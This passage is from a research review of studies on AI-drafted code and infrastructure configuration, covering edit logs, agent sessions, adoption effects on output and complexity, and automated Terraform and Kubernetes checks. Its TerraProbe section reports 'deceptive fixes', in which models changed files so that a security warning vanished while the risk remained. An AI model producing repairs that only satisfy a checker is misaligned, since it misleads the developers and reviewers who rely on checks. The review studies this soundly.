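| Improving quality | 14% | Fixing syntax or adding a comment |
| Customising | 10% | Replacing a value or renaming a variable |
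| Removing the suggestion | 9% | Deleting it or turning it into a comment |

The most common light edit in Lightspeed's logs is replacing a value, but the category that includes this edit makes up only a tenth of DECODE. Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of files, since a program's author has logic to extend and an Ansible task consists largely of settings. The counting also differs. DECODE counts every saved version, so a suggestion that someone reworked 20 times has 20 times the weight of one they changed once.

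DECODE probably understates heavy rewriting. To make sure an edit belonged to a suggestion, the researchers discarded versions that no longer resembled the suggestion enough, except where the developer had removed it completely. If a developer kept reworking a suggestion until little of it remained, the last edits may be missing. The dataset also leaves out every suggestion that developers rejected.

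*Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's logs to study what developers do immediately after a draft appears. The logs cover Transform Code, a feature in Google's code editor that lets a developer select some code, type a short request such as "simplify this" and accept or reject the proposed change. The data come from four weeks in early 2025 and from people who used the feature at least 24 times.

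| Next action in the same code | After accepting | After rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | 32.9% | 20.1% |
| Typing | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| Asking Transform Code again | 11.9% | 24.3% |
| Pasting | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Cutting | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Nam and colleagues counted only cases in which the developer did something else in the same part of the code within ten minutes, so the figures leave out changes that people accepted and left alone. Some of the typing may also have been for the next task. When the researchers read about 130 pairs of successive requests for the same code, around half of the pairs were for different tasks. Adding the first two rows therefore does not show that developers had to correct about 62% of accepted changes, which is roughly how Liang and colleagues read the figures.

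About 7% of requests repeated the previous one word for word, and one developer sent the same request up to 13 times. Developers who reworded a request usually changed little. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the effort of writing a better prompt against the help they expect from it, and often decide to make the edit by hand.

The researchers also examined 72 requests that produced unsatisfactory results. In 28 of them, the developer left out a detail such as the value, name or type to use. In another case, the tool added a library correctly only when the request gave the library's path and mentioned the build rule that needed it. This problem is probably more common in requests for configuration files, which contain many site-specific values. A program that filled in missing details from the surrounding code fixed 9 of 33 unsatisfactory results, but it could not supply details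 that the code didn't contain.

### Coding-agent sessions

Lightspeed and Transform Code wrote a few lines at a time. Agents now produce much larger drafts. Barrak and colleagues report that 34.0% of infrastructure pull requests from openly declared agents create something new, compared with 21.4% of human ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest record of how people treat such drafts. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves agent sessions next to the commits they led to. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

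In the September 2026 version of the dataset, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit. Developers deleted 29.8%, and the agent or the developer overwrote the remaining 10.8% before committing. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them, the deleted lines did not reappear in the commit in any form.

These shares come from the 48% of sessions in which the researchers could match lines to commits unambiguously. In the first version of the dataset, from April, the surviving share was 44.3%. Better agents may explain part of the rise, but the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707, so the two versions cover different groups of developers.

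The surviving share of 59.4% is probably too high, because Entire saves a session only when the developer commits something, so the dataset omits sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent did. If those sessions accounted for a fifth of all the lines that agents wrote, the surviving share would be 0.8 × 59.4%, or about 48%.

Developers also made corrections in conversation. In the Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of their prompts, for example by reporting that a fix had failed. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model identified the objections, and it matched human judgement in only 79 of 100 test cases. Edit distance doesn't measure this work, because a developer who types "use port 5433" and lets the agent make the change has not edited the file.

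### Time saved

None of these datasets has a comparison group, so none shows how long the work would have taken by hand. Lightspeed's results are consistent with either a large time saving or a small time loss, depending on how quickly its users could have written the tasks themselves.

In an invented example, someone asks for 100 drafts and, as in Lightspeed's logs, leaves 40 unedited and edits 9 lightly. Each draft takes 15 seconds to wait for and read, and each light edit takes 20 seconds. The other 51 drafts save nothing, because repairing or replacing them takes as long as writing the tasks from scratch. Writing a task by hand takes two minutes for a user who has to look up Ansible's settings and 30 seconds for one who knows them.

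| | Two minutes by hand | 30 seconds by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks without drafts | 200 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 100 tasks with drafts | 130 minutes | 53.5 minutes |
| Time change | −35% | +7% |

Both users would have a strong acceptance rate of 49%. Sahoo and colleagues report that 43% of the positive comments praised productivity, but the commenters had chosen to leave feedback and had no measured times to compare.

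Baumann and colleagues report that developers spent a median of 5.5 minutes of session time per 100 committed lines when they and the agent both wrote code, 10.7 when the agent wrote nearly everything, and 7.6 when they wrote all the committed code themselves. Developers in the last group still used an agent, for example to explain code or find a bug, so their time is not a baseline for working without AI. The times also leave out any work before or after the session, and developers may have chosen different kinds of task for each way of working.

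Logs can measure time saved if developers are randomly assigned to get the tool. Google's 2024 trial used random assignment, but no such experiment appears to exist for Lightspeed.

### Unnoticed errors

The logs look the same whether an unedited draft was correct or the user did not read it carefully enough to find its errors. Lightspeed's 24,811 unedited drafts are therefore an upper limit on the number that were right as written, not counting correct drafts that users rejected or changed for reasons of taste.

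*When to Show a Suggestion?*, a 2023 study of Copilot by Mozannar and colleagues, explains why the gap is hard to close with more logging. Copilot's logs record only moments, such as when a suggestion appears and when the programmer accepts it. The study calls what the programmer does between those moments, including reading and checking, a "latent state", meaning that the logs do not capture it. A 30-second pause could therefore be careful checking or a telephone call.

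Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. The researchers warn that the higher rate could mean better code or less scrutiny, which is a reason not to treat kept lines as a sign of quality. A security scanner found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 added lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. This fits the explanation of less scrutiny, although the groups may also have worked on different kinds of project.

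A third of the new problems the scanner found were in configuration. These were GitHub build workflows that referred to someone else's code by a movable label, such as "v4". The owner of that code can later attach the label to a different version, so the workflow may run code its author never reviewed. Until then the file works normally, and a developer has no obvious reason to edit the line.

### Why people delete drafts

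Lightspeed users accepted and then deleted 7,436 drafts, which could represent very different amounts of wasted time depending on why they deleted them. Sahoo and colleagues say they cannot tell why, but suggest that users may have found the grey text hard to read and accepted it to see it properly before removing it. Users may also have been trying out different labels to see which gave the best result.

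Removing a draft right after reading it takes a few seconds, but a developer who deletes it after a failed run on a server could already have searched for the fault for an hour. DECODE suggests that both early and late removals happen with ordinary code. Developers' first edit removed the suggestion 21% of the time, and 23% of attempts to customise a suggestion led directly to its removal. Developers removed suggestions an average of 23.6 minutes after accepting them, though a few very late removals may have raised that figure.

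A tool could prompt users for a reason when they delete a recent draft, with choices such as "wrong module", "wrong values" or "only wanted to read it". Many users would ignore the prompt, and those who answered might not be typical. Mozannar and colleagues' method, in which programmers label a recording of their own session, would give fuller answers from far fewer people.

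## Company rollouts, project histories and later maintenance

Unlike usage logs, company rollouts and public project histories can be used to compare work done with and without AI, because some engineers or projects take up a tool while similar ones do not. In most of these comparisons, adopters produce more code or merge more changes. Open-source adopters' code also becomes more complex and stays that way. None of the studies timed work on configuration files.

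### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

A before-and-after comparison can mislead when a project is also gaining contributors. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, found that vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, merged an average of 38 pull requests a month between February and September 2023 and 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. They also found that the number of people contributing each month had grown steadily, by about ten a month. They had no comparison group, so they do not credit the growth to AI tools.

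Difference-in-differences is the usual remedy. Researchers measure how much the adopters changed, subtract how much similar non-adopters changed over the same months, and credit the tool with the rest. Here is an invented example for projects that adopt a coding agent:

| | Merged changes a month, before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Similar non-adopters | 25 | 30 | +20% |

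Without the agent, the adopters would presumably have grown by 20% too, from 20 to 24. They reached 30, so the estimated effect is 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25, or +25%. Researchers usually do the subtraction in logarithms, which gives the same answer:

**(log 30 − log 20) − (log 30 − log 25) = 0.223, and e^0.223 = 1.25**

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the agent. If the adopting projects had also recruited new maintainers that month and would have reached 30 anyway, the agent's true effect would be zero, but the calculation would still give +25%.

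Researchers can't test this assumption directly, because they can't observe the adopters without the tool. They can only make it more plausible. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, matched each adopter with up to three projects in the same programming language whose activity had followed a similar course. It found no clear sign that the two groups had been drifting apart in the months before adoption.

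Projects also adopt tools in different months, so a standard regression may compare later adopters with early ones that the tool has already changed. He et al. avoided this by fitting their model only to months without Cursor. They then used it to predict each adopter's figures for the months after adoption and averaged the differences from the actual figures.

Researchers who study public projects have to infer adoption from traces, such as a settings file or a pull request with an agent's name on it. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, the median project had only one or two agent pull requests in three months, so an "adopter" may hardly use the tool. Some of the comparison projects probably use AI without leaving a trace. Both errors make the estimated effect smaller than the true one. But the estimate may be too large if the projects that adopted early were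 about to become busier anyway.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Microsoft knows which of its engineers use which tools, so its researchers did not have to infer this from traces. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tens of thousands of engineers after the company made two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, widely available in early 2026. Microsoft owns GitHub.

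The researchers first examined which engineers tried Copilot CLI, leaving out those with access to Claude Code. Use by colleagues was the strongest predictor of trying it. If more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had used the tool in the past two weeks, an engineer had about three times the odds of trying it that week. Engineers who merged more code were more likely to try it and to keep using it. Those who had used Copilot in their code editor before the rollout were more likely to try the new tool but had 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing to use it, perhaps because they had a familiar alternative.

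To estimate the effect on output, the researchers counted the pull requests merged per day until 29 April by engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January (the adopters). They divided engineers who had never used either agent into ten comparison groups, and used 15 months of earlier records to learn how the adopters' daily figures moved with those of the groups. From the groups' figures after 5 January, they then predicted what the adopters would have merged without the agents. This method differs from difference-in-differences mainly in how it builds the comparison, and it depends on a similar assumption.

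Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers tested the method by treating October 2025 as the rollout date and found an effect close to zero (−1.1%, interval −10.6% to +8.6%). An older difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but something that began in January, such as a product launch that kept the adopters busy, still could.

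Early adopters may gain more than later ones, so the 24% gain may not apply to a whole company. That gain is also on top of existing AI help, because Microsoft's engineers had been able to use Copilot in their editors for years.

A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with and without an agent. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more days of use. The 50.1% probably overstates the effect because the analysis removes company-wide holidays but not individual leave, when an engineer uses no agent and merges little. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association, since heavy use may also go with easier work.

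The same kind of comparison showed a gain of 24.9% for Copilot CLI and 11.4% for Claude Code. The researchers suggest that engineers may use the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better. They work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI, and say this may have shaped their questions and interpretation.

### Open-source projects that adopted agents

The gains in open-source projects depended on which tools the developers had used before. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) treated a project as having adopted an AI agent from the date of the agent's first pull request, which was usually between April and July 2025. They split the adopters by whether the project already contained settings files for an AI code editor such as Cursor.

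In the 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, monthly commits rose by 36%, with an interval of about 23% to 51% implied by the published standard error. In the 117 projects that had used an AI editor, commits rose by 3%, with an interval of about −14% to +23%. Agents may add less where developers already have AI help, but the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial gain.

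The 36% estimate is probably too high. Agarwal and colleagues included only adopters with at least ten agent pull requests, so every adopter stayed active for a while, but a comparison project could become inactive after matching. The adoption month also has to contain a pull request, which guarantees some activity, and it shows the largest jump in commits (+111%). However, activity stayed higher for the next six months, which that requirement alone cannot explain.

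### Why merged changes are a weak measure of time saved

Like Cui and colleagues' counts, commits and merged pull requests measure output, so they show time saved only if developers work the same hours on changes of the same size. In that case, merging 24% more changes at Microsoft means that each one took 19% less time. If the adopters worked 10% longer, the saving per change falls to 11% (1.10 ÷ 1.24 = 0.89).

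Developers may also take on different kinds of work. In a survey at Microsoft, one engineer described splitting a huge test project into five files, a job they would never have attempted before. Such projects may be worth doing, but they save no time on the work developers already do.

Counting merged pull requests makes repairs look like extra output. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to write a Terraform file by hand and merges it in one pull request. With an AI draft, she merges the file after 10 minutes, then repairs it in two more pull requests that take 15 minutes each. She has spent 40 minutes instead of 30, but her output, measured in merged pull requests, has tripled.

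A count per author also leaves out the people who review the changes. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of professional engineers who used AI assistants, one in October 2024 and one in April 2025, with 95 people answering both. Of the respondents, 82% said they spent less time writing code with AI, and their focus had moved somewhat from creating code to checking it. Everyone in the study used AI throughout and estimated their own time, so the answers indicate the direction of the shift but not its size.

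Extra code does not necessarily lead to more finished software either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. The gains were far smaller at later stages. Quartz (2026) gives the study's figures for interactive agents as 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to steps that still depend on people. They also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

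Counting lines, reviews or releases would therefore give three very different answers for the same developers. A pooled estimate has the same problem if it combines commit counts with timed tasks, as Maier and colleagues' meta-analysis does.

### Speed and complexity after adopting Cursor

Output is also a poor guide to whether the code stays easy to change. He et al. compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. They dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor settings file and followed the projects until August 2025.

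In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have without Cursor, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by 28.6% on average, while the number of commits showed no clear change.

The researchers measured quality with SonarQube, the code-checking program whose repair-time estimates an earlier section discussed. Two of its measures rose and stayed high:

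- Static-analysis warnings, which flag possible bugs, security problems and untidy code, rose by 30.3% (interval about 18% to 44%).
- Cognitive complexity rose by 41.6% (about 27% to 57%). This score estimates how hard code is to follow, and it increases with every branch or loop, especially when one sits inside another.

Both are totals for the whole project, so they grow as a project gets bigger even if the new code is no worse than the old. When He and colleagues used a second model that accounted for the amount of code in each project, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Most of the extra warnings and complexity therefore came with the extra code. That code still has to be maintained, but the 41.6% does not measure a fall in the quality of each line.

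Why the speed gain faded is less clear. Projects with more warnings and higher complexity later added less code, but He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the gain, which they consider unlikely. They think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. Output was still higher in months when someone edited the Cursor settings file, a sign of continued use, but this is weak evidence because busy months bring more edits of every kind.

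Microsoft's gain did not fade over four months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the newer agents may be better. They also followed a fixed group of engineers, whereas a project's average can fall as less keen contributors start using the tool. Their study did not measure complexity or warnings, so it cannot show whether these rose along with the lasting gain.

### The next developer's work

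SonarQube's scores are only a stand-in for the effort of changing code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, measured that effort more directly, in an experiment that they had registered in advance. It ran from October 2024 to January 2025 in two phases:

1. Participants added a feature to a Java web application. Those who habitually used AI assistants and preferred to work with them did so, and the others worked without.
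2. Each of 75 new participants received one of the finished solutions, chosen at random, and had to extend it without AI.

In all, 151 people completed a task, 95% of them professional developers. The second phase is the randomised trial. If AI had made the code harder to understand, the people who inherited it should have taken longer or produced worse code.

One study found no significant advantage from AI-assisted code in completion time, the share of code covered by tests, or CodeHealth, a score that falls when code contains patterns that are hard to work with. Any advantage was small and very uncertain. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for people who used AI, but they were not randomly assigned to use it, so this is not a trial result.

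The lack of a difference is limited evidence that none exists. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but got 75. With that number, they had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting one of a fifth. The timing was also imprecise, because about half of all participants did not finish in a single sitting, and the researchers replaced many recorded times with participants' own estimates, to the nearest half hour.

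In the trial, only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to a second developer. It therefore measured how easy working code is to extend, and did not test whether a configuration file would fail three months later. The developers used AI assistants from late 2024, mostly before developers began to hand whole tasks to agents.

### Projects that commit instruction files

If complexity grows because agents do not know a project's conventions, written instructions might limit it. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues had studied. A program sorted 509 of them by the AI files they contained in November 2025. It found none in 236 projects. The other 273 had at least a rules file such as CLAUDE.md, a settings file for an AI tool or a similar document, and some had more elaborate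 files, such as definitions of specialised agents.

The main comparison covers projects where agents were the first visible AI tool. The last two rows of the table below show its results alongside the earlier ones. An asterisk marks changes too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Adopting projects | Number | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (He and colleagues) | 806 | +3%* | +29% | +30% | +42% |
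| Agents as first AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | 401 | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agents after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | 117 | +3%* | −6%* | +19%* | +43% |
| Agents first, no AI files (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues) | 214 | +38% | +48% | +24% | +53% |
| Agents first, with AI files (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues) | 182 | +28% | +69% | +14% | +27% |

Projects with AI files added more code than those without, but their complexity rose half as much. The researchers recommend that teams commit at least a rules file and a coding-standards document before or soon after they start using agents. They call their findings "hypothesis-generating", with good reason.

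The most serious problem is timing. Only 3.8% of the 182 projects with AI files, or about seven, had committed one before the month they adopted agents. In the rest, the files arrived with the agents or later, so they cannot have protected the code from the start. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that teams may have written the files in response to quality problems, in which case the true benefit would be larger than measured. But teams that write rules may also review changes more strictly, which could account for the whole difference.

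The projects with instruction files were also more established, with a median of 389 pull requests compared with 87 for those without. They probably had larger codebases, where the same amount of new code raises total complexity by a smaller percentage. Teams that write instruction files may also use stronger models.

The difference could also be due to chance. Based on the published standard errors, complexity rose by between 21% and 92% in projects without files and between 9% and 47% in projects with them. These ranges overlap widely, and the difference is not significant in a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. When the researchers added the projects that had used AI editors first, the gap in warnings almost vanished (+23% without files, +20% with them).

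The Cursor study suggests the same. He and colleagues identified adopters by their Cursor settings files, so all 806 projects had committed the kind of file that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues count as AI configuration. Complexity in those projects still rose by 41.6%. The Cursor study covered older tools and a different period, but having a file was not enough to prevent the increase. Neither study examined what the files contained or whether an AI model had drafted them.

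Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also examined AI files in private company projects and found that 73.8% of them never changed after the first commit, but Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that most instruction files in public projects had changed at least once. The company figure covers many kinds of AI file, including settings and command templates that may need little upkeep. An unchanged file takes no time to maintain, but it can become outdated. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 agent failures in one repository, and stale documentation accounted for 48 of them.

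### System configuration files after the merge

No published study appears to have tracked how often AI-drafted system configuration files fail after maintainers merge them, or how long the repairs take. The studies of open-source projects measured whole codebases, mostly in languages such as TypeScript and Python. Their totals may include Terraform files and build workflows, but the researchers did not report these separately.

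The quality measures would also miss much of what goes wrong in configuration files. Cognitive complexity counts branches and loops, and an ordinary Kubernetes manifest has none. The manifest that requested 400m of memory instead of 400Mi would score as well as the correct version. Borg and colleagues' design would work better for configuration files. Researchers could give administrators a set of merged manifests, some AI-drafted and some hand-written, and time them as they add a service or find a planted fault.

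Project histories would be an easier place to start, because Barrak and colleagues have already identified infrastructure pull requests with traces of an agent. Researchers could check how soon someone changed the same lines again, compare agent-written and human-written changes within the same project, and read a sample of the later edits to separate repairs from routine updates. Some changes counted as human would be AI drafts that left no trace, which would make any difference look smaller than it is. Commit dates would show when a repair was committed, but not how long someone spent looking for the fault.

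## Automated checks of AI-written system configuration

Researchers have run many tests of AI-written system configuration files without human participants. These tests can show how often a draft works as written and which errors remain for someone to find, but not how long the corrections take.

### Five layers of checking

Suppose a developer asks for a firewall rule that lets the application servers, at addresses 10.0.4.0 to 10.0.4.255, reach the orders database. A model drafts this Terraform file:

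```hcl
resource "aws_security_group" "orders_db" {
  description = "Access to the orders database"
  vpc_id      = var.vpc_id

  ingress {
    description = "PostgreSQL"
    from_port   = 5432
    to_port     = 5432
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["10.0.0.0/8"]
  }
}
```

The address range is wrong. The correct value, `10.0.4.0/24`, covers 256 addresses, but `10.0.0.0/8` covers nearly 17 million, which may include every machine in the company. The file can go through five layers of checking:

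1. Parsing. Terraform has to be able to read the file, so a missing bracket would fail here.
2. Validation. `terraform validate` would reject a misspelt setting, such as `cidr_block` without the final "s". For Kubernetes, a schema check does the same job.
3. Scanning. Checkov, a security scanner, may warn about ports that are open to the whole internet, but `10.0.0.0/8` is a private range.
4. Deployment. `terraform plan` lists the changes that Terraform would make, and `terraform apply` makes them. A network identifier that doesn't exist may cause an error only at this point.
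5. Intent. Someone has to establish whether the running system does what the developer wanted.

The draft would probably pass the first four layers, as would the earlier Kubernetes file that requested 400m of memory. To automate the fifth, a developer has to write the intent as a rule that a program can test, such as allowing only `10.0.4.0/24` to reach port 5432. Anyone who can write that test already knows the right value, so for a short file, writing the test may take longer than correcting the file.

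Passing one automated check is weak evidence that a configuration will pass the others. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) tested seven models on 17 tasks and found that valid syntax, a working plan and compliance with security rules were partly independent of one another.

### How often a first draft works

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of deployment, though it used older models. It had six models write templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, from 153 descriptions of cloud systems, and deployed the templates in an empty Amazon test account. Between 20.8% and 30.2% of first drafts deployed, depending on the model. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed during deployment.

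The most common error, about 15% of the total, was a parameter with no value, such as the name of a login key or a network. The models seemed to write the files as if these resources already existed and the user would fill in the names. A developer who knows the names can do that quickly, but she has to create any resource that doesn't exist.

Templates that deployed could still be wrong. In a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the final templates had all the required resources and settings. The templates passed 75.3% of the individual security policy checks, but only 8.4% of them passed every relevant policy. A typical template therefore needed a few security corrections rather than a rewrite.

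Other tests of models from the same period also found low success rates:

- In *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026), models had to change existing projects written with Amazon's CDK, which describes cloud resources in ordinary programming languages. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34 of 100 tasks. It passed 53.1% of the individual tests, so some of its failed drafts were partly right.
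- Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, raised the success rate on 458 Terraform tasks from 27.1% to 62.6% by giving the model structured information about Terraform's settings. With that help, 75.3% of the files were technically valid, so about one valid file in six still did not do what the task described.
- Ghaleb and Rathnayake (2025), in *Can LLMs Write CI?*, found that GPT-4o's build workflows matched the reference exactly in only 3% of cases, though a workflow can differ from the reference and still be correct. The model also left out steps and inserted generic values, such as `example_input` where the task needed `username`.

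Some low scores may reflect flaws in the test as much as in the model. Nekrasov and colleagues found that only 59% of the reference answers in the existing benchmark they built on passed `terraform plan`. They corrected the faulty ones before running their experiments.

### Feeding the checker's results back

Newer models do better, especially when they can see the results of a check and try again. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, asked three models to repair 70 faulty files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes. The files came from Checkov's own test suite, and each broke a different Checkov rule. Every model tried to repair every file in three ways, which made 630 runs:

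- The general request asked the model to fix the security problem without saying what it was.
- The detailed request named the broken rule, the affected resource and the lines, and required an answer in a fixed format.
- The feedback method began with the detailed request. If the repair failed, the model saw Checkov's results and could try up to two more times.

A repair succeeded if Checkov could read the file, no longer reported the original problem and reported no new kind of problem. These are the success rates for Terraform:

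| Model | General request | Detailed request | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Checkov could read every repaired Terraform file, including the 50% to 68% that failed after a single attempt. In one failed file, the fault was an unencrypted disk, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the server's public internet address instead. That change looks like a security improvement, so a hurried reviewer might accept it. Given Checkov's results, the model encrypted the disk on its second attempt.

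Kubernetes files were easier to repair. Both Claude models repaired all 20 with each of the three methods. Llama 4 Maverick repaired 45% with the general request, 95% with the detailed one and all of them with feedback. The detailed request produced the only unreadable file in the experiment.

The Terraform figures for single attempts probably understate the models' ability. With the general request, a model could fix a real problem in the file and still fail because Chauhan had chosen a different one. The detailed request named one resource, but the check covered the whole file. Many of the test files contain several faulty resources, so a model could make exactly the repair requested and still fail. Part of the gain from feedback may come from telling the model what the check required.

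Even so, feedback could save a developer a lot of work. With the general request, Claude Opus 4.6 would leave her 27 of the 50 Terraform files to repair, but with feedback it would leave only four, which Checkov would identify. Even with the extra attempts, the feedback method took Opus only about 15 seconds per file on average. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed with feedback on three files that it had repaired with the general request.

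The developer may also have to read the repairs that passed, and their length varies by model. With the general request, Llama 4 Maverick's median Terraform repair changed lines equal to 48% of the original file's length, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Chauhan used Checkov both to give feedback and to judge the result, and did not run `terraform validate` or `terraform plan`. A repair that stopped the warning without removing the danger would have counted as a success.

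### Repairs that only look right

Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, looked for such repairs. They gave three older models a Terraform file and one Checkov warning, and asked for the smallest change that would fix it. Of the 96 files, 28 had a single planted defect and 68 came from real projects. They ran automated checks on each repair. When Terraform could produce a plan to compare with the original, they also judged by hand whether the repair had removed the underlying risk.

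| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original warning gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| No Checkov warnings at all | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Passes `terraform validate` | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| `terraform plan` succeeds | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| Only looks right (real projects) | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

Two of the low figures are weak evidence about the models. The researchers told the models to leave unrelated parts alone, so most files would still have had other warnings after a perfect repair. Many of the real projects also could not produce a plan in the test environment because their dependencies were missing. When the researchers supplied stand-ins, 45 real-project repairs reached the comparison, up from 14.

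The repairs in the last row are more worrying. Alsaid and colleagues call them "deceptive fixes", although they found no evidence that the models meant to deceive. In a typical case, a policy gave an account access to every resource. The model rearranged the policy so that the warning disappeared, but the account kept its access. A developer who relied on the warning would spend no time correcting the policy and would leave the risk in place.

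It is unclear how common such repairs are. Nine of Gemini's ten involved the same Checkov rule, and none occurred in the files with planted defects. The researchers also found none among the 31 further real-project repairs they judged after supplying the stand-ins. If those are the 31 additional files that became testable, Gemini's share falls from 71% (10 of 14) to 22% (10 of 45).

A stricter check, Chauhan's rule against new problems, would probably have rejected nine of Gemini's ten misleading repairs, because each of the nine introduced a new Checkov warning. However, 10 of Gemini's 23 correct repairs to files with planted defects also introduced a new warning, so a developer who applied the rule would have had to look into those too.

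### Putting a known change into the file

Errors can also arise after someone has decided on the right change. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, told two models exactly what to change in a Kubernetes file, such as the memory limit of one named service. An edit counted as correct if it changed that setting and no other. Each model attempted each of the 83 changes five times.

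The models either rewrote the whole file or wrote a diff (a list of lines to remove and add). In a fourth method, which Davineni developed, the model names only the setting and its new value, and an ordinary program makes the edit.

| Method | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole file | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Write a diff | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Write a diff, with up to two retries | 9.2% | 10.8% |
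| Name the setting and let a program edit it | 100% | 100% |

The diffs did so badly because Davineni first applied them strictly, and most had wrong line numbers. GNU patch, a common tool that tolerates such errors, applied 96% of Claude's diffs. But 14% of all the diffs then changed the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring setting, with no error message. This rose to 20% when the tool also ignored differences in spacing, which affects meaning in YAML.

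A Kubernetes file often describes many services in nearly identical blocks, so a change of processor allowance from 100m to 200m can end up in the block for the wrong service. The file still parses, validates and deploys. If the intended service stays slow, the developer may look for the cause in its code without checking whether the edit reached it. A more careful program, which located each edit by its content without guessing, applied only 67.5% of the diffs but made no mistakes.

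Claude Sonnet 5 did well when it rewrote the whole file, but not consistently. On six of the 83 changes, the same request produced a correct file in some attempts and a faulty one in others. Davineni also found that an early limit on answer length had cut off the rewritten file, which reduced Claude's measured success to 2.4%. A low score can therefore result from the test set-up rather than the model.

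About 80 of the 83 changes were in one file, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Davineni's own method can only replace existing single values, so it cannot add a new container. Someone still has to choose the right value. Davineni did not test search-and-replace edits, which many coding agents use.

### Counting the prompts a person writes

A few studies of automated checking also count how often a person has to step in. Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, had GPT-4 write router settings and ran them through checking programs. A script turned each error into a plain-language correction prompt, and a person wrote a prompt only when the automatic ones failed. The researchers measured leverage, the number of automated prompts per human prompt.

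Translating a configuration from Cisco's format to Juniper's took about 20 automated prompts and 2 human ones, a ratio of 10 to 1. In the second task, GPT-4 configured seven routers so that a customer could reach every internet provider but the providers could not reach one another through the network. That took 12 automated prompts and 2 human ones, a ratio of 6 to 1.

Leverage measures how much the checking programs contribute, not how good the model is. Mondal and colleagues point out that it will fall as models improve, because better models need fewer corrections of any kind. If a newer model did the translation with three automated prompts and one human prompt, leverage would fall from 10 to 3, although the person would have written half as many prompts. If a model needed no human prompts, leverage could not be calculated.

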